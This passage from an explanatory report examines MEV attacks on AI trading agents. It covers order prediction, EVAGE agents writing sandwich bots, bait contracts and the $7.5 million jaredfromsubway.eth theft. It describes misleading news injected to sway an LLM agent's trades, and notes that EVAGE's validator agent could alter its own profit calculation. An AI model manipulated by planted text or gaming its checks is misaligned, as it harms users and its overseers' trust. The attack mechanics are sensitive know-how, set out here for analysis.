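Better cryptography could remove the sender's choice. In threshold encryption, each member of a committee of validators holds a piece of the key, and an order can be opened without the sender's agreement if enough members cooperate. The same critique concludes that no existing scheme is secure, fast and compact enough for Ethereum, and that the realistic choice for now is between something like LUCID and nothing.

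Ethereum's protocol currently has no encrypted mempool, although one already runs as an add-on to Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain. In its *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the EIP-8105 team withdrew its bid for a leading place in the Hegotá upgrade and backed LUCID. In *H is for Hardness*, Geth, one of the teams that write Ethereum's software, opposed giving LUCID that place because the design was new and, like other encrypted mempools, disclosed too much about each order. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) graded 62 candidates for Hegotá in September 2026, and neither EIP-8105 nor LUCID was among them. A companion post from the Foundation lists encrypted mempools under later privacy work.

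LUCID depends on FOCIL, the plan to let groups of validators require blocks to include pending transactions. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that developers agreed on 3 December to remove FOCIL from the Hegotá upgrade and concentrate on protection against quantum computers. They still have to ratify the decision, but LUCID now has no place in any scheduled upgrade.

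### What an AI agent can choose for itself

An agent that trades on Ethereum can use a private route, an order-flow auction or a batch auction today without anyone's permission. It can also set a tight slippage tolerance or vary the timing and size of its trades. The remaining defences depend on the people who run the market:

| Defence | What it takes from the attacker | Who could still exploit the order | Who has to adopt it |
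|---|---|---|---|
| Private order flow | Sight of the order | The service and the builders | The agent |
| Order-flow auction | The place in front of the order | The auction's operator and the builders | The agent |
| Batch auction | A different price before and after | Solvers with few rivals | The agent on Ethereum, the exchange elsewhere |
| Private sequencer | Sight of the order | The sequencer's operator | The network's operator |
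| Filtering | The bundle | Attackers who spread out their trades | Builders and validators |
| Encrypted mempool | Sight of the order until its place is final | Attackers who guess well, and dishonest key holders | Ethereum's developers |

The developer of a language-model agent often chooses where the agent's transactions are sent. The model may request a swap of 1,000 USDC for WETH, but the tool that sends the transaction determines where it goes. If the tool uses a public address by default, even a model that can recognize the risk of a sandwich attack can do little about it unless the tool offers an alternative. A developer can remove the problem for every user of the tool by changing that default.

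Agents can also choose which network to trade on. Algithami describes layer-2 networks as often the practical choice for agents that trade frequently, because transactions there are fast and cheap. These networks usually have a private sequencer, so the agent sends all its orders to a single company, which can build a complete record of how the agent trades.

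## Predicting the orders of a trading agent

A trader can profit from an order it cannot see if it can predict that the order is coming. This is the usual situation outside public blockchains, because stock exchanges and most other markets don't show what investors are about to do. A front-runner there has to infer upcoming orders from an investor's finances, habits or earlier trades, and it has to act without a bundle, so a wrong guess costs money. Even so, large investors on stock exchanges pay noticeably more when fast traders trade alongside them. The evidence about AI agents is much weaker. It consists mainly of a simulation and a vendor's estimate that agents lose $50 million a quarter, and the estimate isn't based on any measurement.

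### Forced sellers

An order is easiest to predict when the trader has no choice about placing it. For instance, a hedge fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when the price falls, because the lender demands more collateral. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) worked out what other large traders do when they know such a sale is coming.

In their model, the price falls whenever the large traders sell, because long-term investors take the extra shares only at a lower price. In one example, two large traders hold 8 shares each, the price is 116, and every share they sell lowers it by 1. One trader runs into difficulty and has to sell everything:

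1. While the distressed trader sells its 8 shares, the other trader, the predator, sells its own 8. The price falls to 100.
2. Once the distressed trader has finished, the predator buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price recovers to 110.

If the predator had kept its shares during the sale, the distressed trader would have sold at an average price of 112. It gets an average of 108 instead, so it loses 32 in total. The predator gains the same 32, because it sells 8 shares at an average of 108 and buys 8 back at an average of 104.

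The predator needs to know who has to sell, how much they hold and when they have finished, but it doesn't need to see any individual order. It profits from the victim's effect on the price, so it keeps selling for as long as the victim is pushing the price down, even below 110, where the price will eventually settle.

Competition among predators helps the victim here, unlike competition among searchers in a sandwich auction. Each predator wants to buy back before the others do, so they stop selling earlier. In a version of the example where a third of the traders are in distress, the price falls 3.3 below its eventual level with two predators, 0.8 with six and 0.3 with eighteen. Colluding predators could restore the larger fall. If the healthy traders have enough spare money, they buy from the start and nobody preys on the seller.

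Predators can also cause the sale they profit from. Suppose a fund has to liquidate if its wealth drops below some threshold, and a loss has left it just above. Other traders' selling can then push it below the threshold, even though it would have survived otherwise.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's real cases are mostly anecdotal, such as press reports that banks sold the same assets as the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The official inquiry into the 1987 stock market crash found that some institutions using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fall, sold mechanically whatever the price. Other traders expected more of these sales and sold ahead of them. They could do this without machine learning because the institutions followed predictable rules.

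### Large orders split into pieces

Investors who are not in distress can hide their intentions better. A pension fund that wants to buy many shares usually splits the order into small purchases over several hours. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2016) examines how high-frequency trading firms, whose programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, respond to such orders. It combines the records of four large institutional investors with the trades of ten high-frequency firms in Swedish shares from January 2011 to March 2013. The 5,910 institutional orders in the sample averaged $1.94 million and 135 trades each.

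In the first hour of an order, the fast traders tended to take the other side, selling to a buyer and buying from a seller. When an order went on for several hours, they switched and traded in the same direction as the investor. They didn't recognise even the largest orders at the start, which suggests that they learned from the early pieces. The researchers also looked at days with similar market conditions on which none of the four investors was trading. The fast traders traded against price movements on those days too, but they didn't switch to trading with them.

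On average, the investors traded at prices 7.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) worse than the price when they started. This cost was 3.4 basis points lower when the fast traders traded in the opposite direction to the order by one standard deviation, about $235,000 of net trading. It was 12.5 basis points higher when they traded in the same direction by a similar amount. In dollars, the increase was $3,024 per order, while the fast traders' revenue rose by $1,244.

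These are associations, and fast traders may not have caused the whole increase. An investor who buys for hours often has good reason to think the shares are too cheap, so the price might have risen anyway. The fast traders joined orders that were followed by larger lasting price changes, and van Kervel and Menkveld's published version (2019) also reports that they joined the most informed orders. This doesn't fit the forced-seller model, in which the victim sells for lack of money and the price recovers afterwards. Finance researchers call joining an informed order partway through "back-running", a term that has a different meaning for blockchains. Investors with smaller orders may even benefit, because the fast traders take the other side of those orders before they know which orders will last.

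### A simulated agent and its observer

Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their agent looks for price differences between blockchains, buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear. In theory it chooses the size of its trade by the formula

x* = p(μ − p) / (λσ²),

where p is the price at which it buys, μ the price at which it expects to sell, σ² the uncertainty about that selling price, and λ a number that the developer sets to make the agent more or less cautious. Everything except λ comes from market data. An observer who makes the same estimates from that data could therefore work out λ from a single trade and predict the size of the next one.

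The experiment itself is simpler. A simulated agent trades about once every ten periods, and a simulated attacker looks at its last 20 trades. The attacker predicts the time of the next trade from the typical interval, and the route (the pair of blockchains) from the one the agent has used most often. The researchers then add more and more randomness to the agent's timing, size and route:

| Randomness (0 to 1) | Time correct | Route correct | Both correct |
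|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

Randomness also reduces the agent's profit, because the agent trades at worse times, in worse sizes and on worse routes. But small deviations in size cost little, because the expected cost rises with the square of the typical deviation. Halving the deviation cuts the cost to a quarter. Ye and colleagues recommend a moderate level of randomness, about 0.4 to 0.6.

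The results are weak evidence about real agents, because the researchers simulated both sides and programmed the agent to repeat itself. An attacker who assumes repetition is therefore bound to be right every time. The attacker also never trades and doesn't predict the size of the order, so the experiment measures predictability, not losses. The recommended range comes from the point where a profit curve crosses a protection curve, but the two curves use different scales, so the crossing depends on how the chart is drawn. The paper does analyse 23,000 real swaps, but only to measure price differences between blockchains.

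An attacker can profit from predictions that are usually wrong. In the earlier example pool with a 0.3% fee, sandwiching a swap of 100,000 USDC earned 977 USDC after gas. If the victim's swap never arrives, buying and selling back costs about 67 USDC, including gas. An attacker who knew the size of the swap would break even by being right 6.4% of the time, so even the 7.6% accuracy against the most random agent would be profitable.

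That calculation assumes that the pool's price stays the same while the attacker waits, which is unlikely for a token that also trades elsewhere. The attacker's purchase raises the price by about 1%, and arbitrageurs would soon sell into the pool and bring it back down. The agent would then pay close to the normal price, and the attacker would take a loss. Attacks on predicted orders are more plausible when the token trades in only one pool, or when the attacker can predict almost exactly which block will include the order.

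When such an attack works, a slippage tolerance gives the agent little protection, because the attacker buys before the agent asks for a quote. The agent would need to compare the quote with prices elsewhere, or with the pool's price a few minutes earlier.

### Transfers that announce the next trade

An attacker can predict an agent's second transaction without statistics when the first one reveals it. This can happen when a trader uses a bridge, a service that takes in tokens on one blockchain and pays them out on another.

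*Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025) found 242,535 completed arbitrages between nine blockchains from September 2023 to August 2024. About two thirds used tokens that the trader already held on both chains, and the median time between the two trades was 9 seconds. When the trader used a bridge, the median was 242 seconds overall, 162 seconds for bridges run by third parties, and 1,030 seconds for the official bridges between Ethereum and the networks built on it. The transfer took up most of that time. Anyone watching the first chain could see the tokens leave and guess that the trader would sell them on arrival.

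Some bridges reveal much more. They let a user swap tokens as part of the transfer, and publish the swap instructions on the first chain so that independent operators can carry out the swap on the second. The instructions include the pool, the amount and the least the user will accept. *The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies two such bridges, Symbiosis and deBridge. An attacker can read the instructions, buy on the second chain before the swap arrives there, and sell after it goes through. 95% of transfers finish within 100 seconds on Symbiosis and within 35 seconds on deBridge.

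In one case on Ethereum, a user swapped WETH for an obscure token called MXY. The attacker bought seven blocks before the user's swap and sold five blocks after it, earning 0.034 WETH, or 21.4% before gas. An ordinary sandwich bot attacked the same swap and earned 0.8%.

Li and colleagues searched 4,765,366 transfers from November 2022 to April 2026 and found 19,390 possible attacks, with a total profit of $558,069, or about $29 each. The first version of the paper reported $5.27 million from two months of Symbiosis transfers, and Ye and colleagues still cite that figure. The revised total is about a tenth as large, although it covers more than three years and a second bridge.

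Even the revised count probably includes many coincidences. It includes cases where the attacker's second trade comes up to 100 blocks (20 minutes on Ethereum) after the victim's, and where the attacker's two trades differ in size by up to 10%. More than a third of the cases are in pools that trade WETH against dollar-linked tokens, where an active trader could easily buy and sell within that time for other reasons. The rates of profit and loss are also spread roughly evenly around zero, as they would be in ordinary trading, although an attacker who has to wait for the victim's swap would also lose money fairly often. Li and colleagues acknowledge false detections and call their results approximate.

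In 1,461 of the possible attacks, the victim's swap took place on Ethereum, and 80% of those swaps had apparently gone to builders privately. Private routing on the second chain can't hide details that the first chain has already published. A bridge could avoid the problem by publishing only which tokens the user wants to exchange and choosing the pool on arrival. An agent can avoid it by keeping tokens on both chains, though this ties up more money.

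Li and colleagues don't identify which of the victims, if any, were AI agents.

### Do agents that share a model trade alike?

Ye and colleagues assume that AI agents follow fixed or nearly fixed policies. This is true by definition for a bot but doubtful for a language-model agent, whose answers can vary. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports on the experiment *Replayable Financial Agents*, which gave agents identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. According to the survey, the most capable models repeated themselves between 50% and 96% of the time, while small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

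Predicting an agent's orders is also harder than getting a model to repeat its answer to identical inputs, because an outsider would rarely know the agent's instructions, memory or model version. But the software around the model may be more predictable than the model itself. If a timer starts the agent every hour and its trading tool always uses the same exchange and slippage tolerance, an observer can predict much about a trade without knowing how the model will reason.

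Agents that share a model could also be predictable as a group. Suppose 100 agents read the same news and each decides to buy ETH with 1,000 USDC in the example pool. No single swap is worth attacking, because each is below the 6,000 USDC threshold. But a trader who expected all 100 swaps within a few minutes could spend 10,337 USDC on ETH beforehand and sell it afterwards. If nobody else moved the price in the meantime, the trader would gain about 980 USDC, the same as from attacking one swap of 100,000 USDC.

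Evidence for such correlation comes from simulations and laboratory tests, and is mixed. Ren and colleagues report that agents with similar prompts made correlated trades in a simulated market. Another study they review found that most models favor technology stocks and large companies, which could lead separate agents to make the same purchases. But in experiments at the Federal Reserve, language-model agents followed the crowd less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

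The Federal Reserve result doesn't rule out correlated trading, because agents can make the same decision without copying one another. Two copies of a model, each relying on its own information, will still tend to agree if they have read the same news. Different instructions, holdings and data would make them agree less often. Economists have standard measures of how much investors trade in the same direction, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied these measures to AI agents in live markets.

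### What AI agents lose

BlockEden.xyz's *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* estimates that MEV bots take more than $50 million a quarter from AI agents. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain access to developers, including those who build agents. The article lists plausible ways agents reveal their plans, such as fixed schedules, constant slippage tolerances and recognisable transaction data, but it doesn't identify any agent wallets that lost money.

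BlockEden.xyz gets the $50 million by multiplying agents' trading volume by an assumed cost of 2% to 4%, but doesn't state the volume or the source of the percentages. To lose $50 million at those rates, agents would have to trade between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion a quarter. Ye and colleagues put AI agents' total payments by early 2026 at $43 million. Payments are not trades, so both figures could be right, but the difference shows how much the $50 million estimate depends on the missing volume.

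The assumed rates are far above the average sandwich loss on public Ethereum trades in early 2026, which was about 0.074%. A cost of 2% would be 27 times as high. Agents might do worse than average, particularly in shallow pools, but the article gives no data showing that they do.

The total is also hard to reconcile with the sandwich counts. They put victims' losses on Ethereum at about $4.2 million a quarter in early 2026, and attackers' gains on Solana at an average of $32 million a quarter. For the total to be right, agents alone would have to lose more than all the victims in those two counts combined. BlockEden.xyz includes other blockchains and other kinds of MEV, which could explain some of the gap, but much of the other MEV is arbitrage, which often costs the trader nothing extra.

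The article also cites, as evidence, pools linked to Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. Weekly transactions by its leading agents rose from about 5,000 to 25,000, while MEV in the pools rose by more than 40%. But more trading normally brings more arbitrage, whether or not the traders are AI agents. If all the MEV had come from these agents' transactions, the amount taken per transaction would have fallen by about 70%.

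No sound public measurement of AI agents' losses appears to exist. To make one, researchers would need a list of wallets that AI agents control, but the ledger doesn't record whether a person, a bot or a language model signed a transaction. They would then have to compare those wallets' losses with those of other traders who made similar-sized swaps in the same pools. Standard sandwich detectors would catch attacks on visible orders but miss most attacks on predicted orders, because the attacker's trades may be many blocks away from the victim's.

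## How AI changes the speed, cost and number of searchers

Language models respond too slowly to compete with trading bots on individual orders, but they can write the bots. In a 2026 experiment, a team of AI agents rebuilt known MEV strategies and moved them to other exchanges and blockchains for less than 60 dollars in model fees. AI therefore lowers the cost of building a searcher but doesn't make it trade faster. It is unknown whether AI has also increased the number of searchers, because the published figures on AI agents count payments and accounts, not searchers.

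### Microseconds, blocks and model replies

The fastest races in trading happen on stock exchanges. When a price changes on one market, quotes for related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Some firms race to trade at the old quotes while the firms that posted them race to cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange, using nine weeks of messages between firms and the exchange from autumn 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

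The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money. But races made up 22% of trading volume in those shares. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of races at 0.42 basis points of all trading, or about $4 on a trade of $100,000. That would be about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide, though this extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. Races have not become slower since. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders arriving within microseconds of each other on CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and treats races as the leading explanation, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this.

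No language model comes close to these speeds. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model, which now has a successor, takes 3.07 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest reasoning effort and 200 seconds at the highest. Switching reasoning off shortens the wait, but measurements by the research group Epoch AI imply that it is still about 2.5 seconds when the prompt is 50,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a small one called Tiny Aya Global, starts to answer in 0.19 seconds, about 19,000 times as long as 10 microseconds.

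Systems in which several models exchange messages before deciding are even slower. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems, timed the popular TradingAgents framework at more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration.

| Event | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Usual winning margin in a London race (2015) | 0.000005 to 0.00001 |
| Bot written by EVAGE plans a simple sandwich attack (median) | 0.0002 |
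| Fastest language model begins to answer | 0.19 |
| Base issues a preliminary confirmation | 0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra begins to answer, lowest effort | 3.07 |
| Ethereum adds a block | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra begins to answer, highest effort | 200 |
| TradingAgents reaches a decision | more than 240 |

Developers can give up some quality for speed. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), which tests language models on simulated high-frequency trading, notes that larger models usually give better answers but take longer. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes hybrids in which a fast component makes routine decisions and passes hard cases to a slower model. It also describes training small models to imitate large ones. This tradeoff affects learning agents less because, once trained, they can run as small programs that don't generate text.

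Ethereum's 12-second slots give a language model enough time for a short answer, and in a sealed auction an early bid has no advantage over a late one that still arrives in time. Cost is the bigger obstacle. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a query with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 15 cents. In late 2024 attackers sandwiched about one public swap in 30, so a model that examined every swap would spend about $4.50 for each victim it found. The average profit per attack in early 2026 was less than $1. A program could discard the unpromising swaps first, but that would require most of the calculation, leaving little for the model to add.

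### A system that writes the bots

Wen and colleagues' EVAGE system avoids the delay by using language models only before trading starts. Its agents write, test and repair a bot's code, and the finished bot runs without them.

Each bot has three parts. A collector searches blockchain data for transactions that might be profitable, a planner works out the trades, and a validator runs them on a private copy of the ledger and calculates the profit. A separate agent writes the code for each part, and a fourth, the orchestrator, assigns the work. When a simulated trade fails, the orchestrator sends the error to the agent whose code caused it. For example, if the planner chose the wrong amount because the collector had misread an exchange's data, the error goes to the collector's agent. This repeats until the bot makes a profit on at least one past transaction.

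All the agents ran on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model several releases behind the current one. To keep the agents from inventing results, EVAGE takes its proof of profit from the simulator's record. This safeguard is incomplete, because the validator's agent may change how the program converts the results into profit.

Dividing the work made a large difference. Wen and colleagues gave a single agent the same goals and three-part plan, then compared its bots with EVAGE's on 10,000 blocks of BNB Chain. The single agent's bots found 109 profitable cases worth 3.81 BNB, the chain's own currency, while EVAGE's found 4,546 worth 31.17 BNB. The single agent fell behind mainly because it overlooked valid opportunities and planned trades that were too large to execute.

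For the main test, the researchers replayed more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of three blockchains, Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain, dating from February to August 2025. They first gave the system published papers, from which it rebuilt six known strategies, and human experts reviewed the resulting code. EVAGE then produced five variants of its own. None of them introduces a new sequence of trades. Each keeps the steps of a known strategy and replaces a short list of possible trade sizes with a wider search. Adding up the results for three types of AMM on Ethereum gives these totals:

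| Strategy | Original (ETH) | EVAGE's variant (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-run of one swap | 4,814 | 39,650 | 8.24 |
| Just-in-time liquidity for one swap | 49,986 | 51,068 | 1.02 |
| Sandwich around several victims | 912 | 14,560 | 15.97 |
| Sandwich with liquidity added partway | 906 | 2,183 | 2.41 |
| Just-in-time liquidity for several swaps | 3,247 | 24,797 | 7.64 |

The system also adapted all 11 strategies from constant-product pools to Uniswap v3 and to Balancer, an exchange whose pools can weight their tokens unequally. It moved six strategies to BNB Chain and two to Base, where only back-running was possible because pending orders are hidden. Less than 1% of the code carried over unchanged between exchange types, so the agents did the rewriting that a programmer would otherwise have to do. The slowest of the six moves to BNB Chain took 2.4 hours. Later strategies could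 reuse what the agents had already built for that chain, and one took much less time than the first three.

The finished bots are fast enough for blockchains. In 90% of cases, they planned an ordinary sandwich within 0.24 milliseconds on a constant-product pool and within 212 milliseconds on Balancer. The slowest variant needed 658 milliseconds, a small part of the twelve seconds between Ethereum blocks. On Base, where preliminary confirmations come every 200 milliseconds, the slower of the two bots needed 23 milliseconds. These times exclude the network delays a live bot would face. They are far too long for a stock exchange race, where firms build their algorithms into hardware.

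### How much of the profit is real

Wen and colleagues call their revenue figures upper bounds. Their replay assumes that no other searcher competed for any past transaction, and it leaves out payment for a place in the block. The ordinary single-victim sandwich, one of the six known strategies, earned 5,020 ETH in the replay. In October 2024 and early 2026, real attackers kept 3% or 4% of what they took. At that rate, even a searcher that won every auction would keep only 150 to 200 ETH.

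The replay also assumes that the attacker saw every transaction in advance, including those users sent privately. This considerably overstates sandwich revenue, because about 85% of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges bypassed the public mempool in early 2026. On BNB Chain, the replay counts attacks that the main builders agreed in 2025 to reject.

The assumption of unlimited capital is also generous. When EVAGE's variant of just-in-time liquidity ran on concentrated pools, 84% of the profitable cases earned less than 0.01 ETH each and together brought in about 5% of the profit. The cases that earned at least 10 ETH required 4,259 ETH on average, which few newcomers could raise.

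Some of the reported improvement over the original strategies may come only from how the profits were priced. In the paper's main example, a trader sold 369 ETH into a busy USDC–WETH pool, which lowered the price there from about 2,596 to 2,566 USDC. EVAGE's back-running variant then bought 733 ETH for 1,904,211 USDC, for a reported profit of 71.3 ETH. The original strategy bought less ETH, for a reported profit of 9.8 ETH. Both profit figures depend on a single price for the whole day, about 2,876 USDC per ETH. That is 11% above the pool's price before the sale, and the price in such a busy pool is unlikely to have differed that much from prices on other exchanges.

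The variant's eightfold gain is doubtful. At a price of 2,596 USDC per ETH, the ETH it bought was worth about 600 USDC less than it cost, while the original strategy made about 0.9 ETH. The variant bought about twice the amount of the trader's swap, the most its search allows, as would be expected if the profit on paper kept growing with every extra ETH. A wider search for trade sizes can exploit an error in the price data as easily as a real opportunity.

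On constant-product pools, the variant of just-in-time liquidity earned 5.41 times as much as the original, which the paper attributes to better sizing. But the variant considered 27.0 million candidate transactions, compared with 4.7 million for the original, so it earned slightly less per candidate.

EVAGE's search also failed on some pools. It assumes that profit rises to a single peak as the trade grows and then falls. On concentrated pools, profit can have several peaks, and the variant that sandwiches several victims earned 245.3 ETH, compared with 244.7 for the original. On Balancer, the same variant often chose front-runs so large that the victims' trades failed, and it found six profitable cases, compared with 100 for the original. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents can't yet adapt their methods to the more complex pools.

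The low cost of writing the code is better established than the profits. The bots' trades executed in simulation on three types of exchange and three blockchains, but no bot traded live, so the experiment doesn't show whether any could win an auction against an established searcher.

### What the counts of AI agents include

By early 2026, AI agents had made more than 140 million payments on blockchains, totaling $43 million, according to Ye and colleagues. The average payment was about 31 cents, which suggests that the agents were buying data or computing services. Even if every payment had been a swap, almost none would have been large enough to interest a sandwich attacker.

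Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reports that more than 150,000 customers of the brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents by late September 2026, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million users. The figure doesn't show how many of the agents had traded, or how much. The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit also offer trading by agents. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain data company Nansen, told Ang that he expected the turning point for retail investors to come in 2027.

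Most of these agents trade on behalf of ordinary customers, so they are more likely to place orders that searchers exploit than to be searchers themselves. There are far fewer searchers. Heimbach and colleagues counted attacks on public Ethereum transactions over three years and found only 195 sandwich bots. Nobody has published how many searchers use code written by a language model, and the ledger can't show this because it records what a bot does but not who wrote it.

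### What cheaper entry would change

If many newcomers attack the same swaps with the same formula, they mostly bid away one another's profits, and victims whose orders were already fully exploited lose no more than before. The total profit is also small. All sandwich attackers on Ethereum together made about $50,000 in 30 days in early 2026. Even if the established operators quit and the bidding grew no fiercer, 100 newcomers splitting that equally would make about $500 each.

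Trading on conventional crypto exchanges may already show this effect. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies a form of arbitrage that needs two trades in quick succession. On Binance, the usual gap between the two trades shrank from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the profit per opportunity fell. The study suggests that growing competition was the cause but doesn't show that it was, and it doesn't attribute the change to AI.

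Cheaper code matters more where few searchers are active. Wen and colleagues describe a "vacuum period" after a new blockchain opens, when competition is low and profits are high. Searchers reached one such network, zkSync, about a month after its release to developers. Agents that can adapt a strategy in hours could make that period much shorter. Users would benefit from quicker arbitrage, but sandwich attacks could also begin sooner on any new chain with a public mempool. EVAGE would be of limited use in the first days, because it tests its bots on past transactions and a new chain has hardly any.

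Small exchanges could lose some of the protection their size has given them. Suppose an unusual exchange offers 200 attackable swaps a year, each worth $1 to a searcher after all trading costs. Nobody would pay a programmer $5,000 to write a bot for it, but if AI cut that cost to $60, the bot would pay for itself in under four months. Attacking the exchange's traders would become worthwhile even though no single trade had become more profitable.

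Small exchanges often have shallow pools, where even small trades can be profitable to attack. Lower coding costs don't reduce the minimum profitable trade size within a given pool, but the most likely new victims are still people making modest trades on obscure exchanges. This is an inference from the costs, and no published count yet shows it happening.

### Newcomers or incumbents

Wen and colleagues expect systems like theirs to open the business to smaller searchers. They argue that a few experienced teams dominate it because the programming is so hard, and that groups of users could run their own bots and keep the proceeds. Connor Howe, founder of the crypto software company Enso, told Ang that five years ago the ability to build an application protected a crypto company from competition, whereas now anyone can build one and the hard part is winning and keeping users. He was talking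 about applications in general, not MEV. The main evidence for searching is EVAGE's replay. It shows that the software has become cheap, but it doesn't show that a newcomer can make money with it.

Searching may become more concentrated because large operators have advantages that AI doesn't remove. Ye and colleagues note that fixed costs exclude small wallets from many opportunities. They found that prices on Ethereum and Arbitrum differed by 0.044% on average. If an arbitrage costs $5 in fees, a $100,000 trade on that difference earns $39 after fees, while a $1,000 trade earns 44 cents before fees and so loses money. Large operators can also spread their costs over more trades and hold tokens ready on several chains, and they can use the same language models as everyone else.

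Existing markets give this view some support. In the London races, the six most active firms won 82% of the time. On Ethereum, one operator dominates sandwich attacks and another, Wintermute, dominates arbitrage with conventional exchanges. These examples show that a few firms can dominate a business whose basic method is public knowledge, but not that AI caused the concentration. The London data predate by years any language model that could write a trading program.

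The evidence for concentration is stronger where incumbents have capital, order flow and a stock of tokens, because cheaper programming removes none of those advantages. Newcomers have better prospects on new chains and small exchanges, where nobody has such a lead and a bot that costs $60 needs to earn very little. Any advantage they gain there may be brief, since an incumbent can deploy its own agents on the same exchange within hours.

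## Traps for trading bots and misleading messages to AI agents

In June 2026 a thief took about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, the dominant sandwich bot on Ethereum. The thief offered the bot small profitable trades until it gave the thief's contracts access to its funds. The theft worked because the bot reacted to an apparent profit the same way every time. An attacker can mislead a language-model agent with words as well as prices. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) changed an agent's trading decisions 62% of the time by adding misleading information to the news it read.

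### Tokens that made sandwich bots lose

In March 2021 the trader Nathan Worsley built Salmonella, a trap for sandwich bots. It was a token that transferred normally for him. When anyone else transferred it, only a tenth of the amount arrived, although the contract's log recorded the full amount. Worsley put the token into a Uniswap pool with ether and sent purchases of it to the mempool as bait. He set the fees slightly too low for quick inclusion so that the purchases would stay visible to bots.

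A bot that attacked one of these purchases paid ether for Salmonella and received only a tenth of the tokens it expected. Its sale then failed, as Worsley explained to CoinDesk (2021), so it was left with the tokens and its ether stayed in Worsley's pool. His main target, a sandwich operation run by the mining group Ethermine, lost more than 68 ETH within hours and another 35 ETH soon after. About 17 other bots lost smaller amounts.

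Bot operators adapted within days. According to Zellic's *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch*, bots now simulate a sandwich before attempting it and skip it if it would make no profit. The simulation reveals the missing tokens.

### Bait that reaches the bot's own funds

Later traps offered a trade that looked profitable and took the money the bot already held. Searchers keep large balances in the contracts that carry out their trades. These contracts must accept calls from the exchanges they use but reject calls from unknown addresses. According to *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post on Flashbots' forum, properly checking whether a caller is a genuine Uniswap pool uses about 450 units of gas, while a cruder check of only who started the transaction uses 8.

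An attacker can get past the crude check by having the bot start the transaction:

1. The attacker creates a token with hidden instructions in its contract, and a pool in which to trade it.
2. The attacker makes a public swap that opens up an arbitrage opportunity in the pool.
3. The bot starts a transaction to take the opportunity.
4. When the token moves, its contract orders the bot's contract to pay out. The check passes because the bot's own operator started the transaction.

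Attackers have also hidden the instructions in a pool, or in the address where a searcher must send a user's refund. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) counts 104 attacks of this general kind, with losses of about $2.76 million, an average of roughly $27,000 per attack. US prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno over a different attack, which baited sandwich bots in 2023.

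### The theft from jaredfromsubway.eth

Before a contract can take tokens from an account, the account has to approve the contract and set a maximum amount. The approval stays open until the contract uses it up or the account cancels it. The thief planned to collect approvals that the bot treated as already used.

The security firms CertiK and Blockaid reconstructed the theft from the ledger. Combining CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* with Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* gives this sequence:

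1. The thief deployed 131 counterfeit tokens that looked like wrapped versions of real ones. Anyone who paid in 1 WETH received 1 fake WETH. The thief also set up pools with mismatched prices, so that wrapping WETH and swapping it through two of them returned more than it cost.
2. The bot found the route. In its first trade, it approved a wrapper to take 0.00739 WETH and ended up with 0.00857, a real gain of about two dollars. The wrapper took the full amount, so no approval stayed open.
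3. About 20 hours later, the thief began using a hidden switch. With the switch on, a wrapper issued fake tokens without taking the bot's WETH. The bot still came out slightly ahead, but the approval remained open.
4. The thief kept raising the stakes. The approvals grew from about 0.007 WETH to 0.6, then 8.6, and finally 92.16 per contract. In all, the bot issued 423 approvals in 42 transactions.
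5. On 20 June, less than an hour after the thief first used the switch, a single transaction drew on all the open approvals. It took 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT, another dollar-linked token.

The switch worked only in the block where the thief set it, so the thief front-ran the bot, paying for a place just ahead of its trade. The simulations that had protected bots from Salmonella were little help here, because each trade did make a profit. The loss came later, in a transaction that the bot had no part in.

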